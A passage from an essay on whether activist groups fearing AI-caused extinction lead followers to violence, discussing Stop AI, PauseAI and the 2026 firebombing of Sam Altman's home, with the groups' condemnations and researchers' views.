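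If the accounts are right, Kirchner went from blocking doors to giving up on nonviolence without changing his mind about AI, which is roughly what we would expect if the consistency challenge is correct. But nobody knows how he reasoned, and the assault began as a quarrel over money. The other members shared his belief about extinction, and when they thought he might act on it violently, they reported their friend to the police and warned the companies they were trying to close. That is hard to explain if their commitment to nonviolence was insincere.

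PauseAI US, which had parted with Stop AI's founders over lawbreaking, distanced itself further from them. Its volunteers sign an agreement to be nonviolent and obey the law, and it does not allow signs with images, such as blood, that might suggest violence. But Kirchner's case does not show that civil disobedience leads to violence, because Kaufmyn sat in front of the same doors and stayed to face her trial.

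### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set fire to an outside gate. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack and of threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later. According to a federal complaint, he had written about "our impending extinction".

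He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, and that in July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Courthouse News reports that the judge who refused him bail acknowledged he might be "seriously mentally ill" but also pointed to the "lengthy" time he had spent preparing. If his lawyer is right, we can learn very little from the case about where a belief in extinction leads someone who is thinking clearly. Even if she is wrong, the fact that he acted on an inference doesn't make it a good one, just as Hill's confidence didn't make his a good one.

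The attack gives some support to the reply about backfiring. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring the violence. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, told Goldman that she kept having to interrupt that work to answer questions about the attack. Nobody has reported that the attack slowed OpenAI's research.

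Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long followed these groups, blamed their rhetoric. If prominent people keep insisting that extinction is imminent, she told Goldman, it "should not be surprising when someone is driven to extreme action". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and warned that ignoring people's concerns can push some of them towards extremes. A speaker can't be responsible for everything a listener does, and people must be free to warn of a danger they sincerely believe in. But Weiss-Blatt has a point about exaggeration, because a group that presents a disputed risk as a certainty removes the doubt that gives its followers one of their best reasons for rejecting force.

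The groups condemned the attack at once. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit and PauseAI's largest single funder, called it "utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) reports that Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over about two years. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one that seemed ambiguous. PauseAI argued that without organised, peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. This is plausible, and Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, made a similar argument to Goldman. But Moreno-Gama had been in contact with two such movements, and if the charges are true, that did not prevent him from carrying out the attack.

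Stop AI said he had once joined its online forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting there. That was a sensible rule for a forum, and if he was ill, an argument might have made no difference. But he left without hearing from its members why people who feared extinction as much as he did thought violence was wrong.
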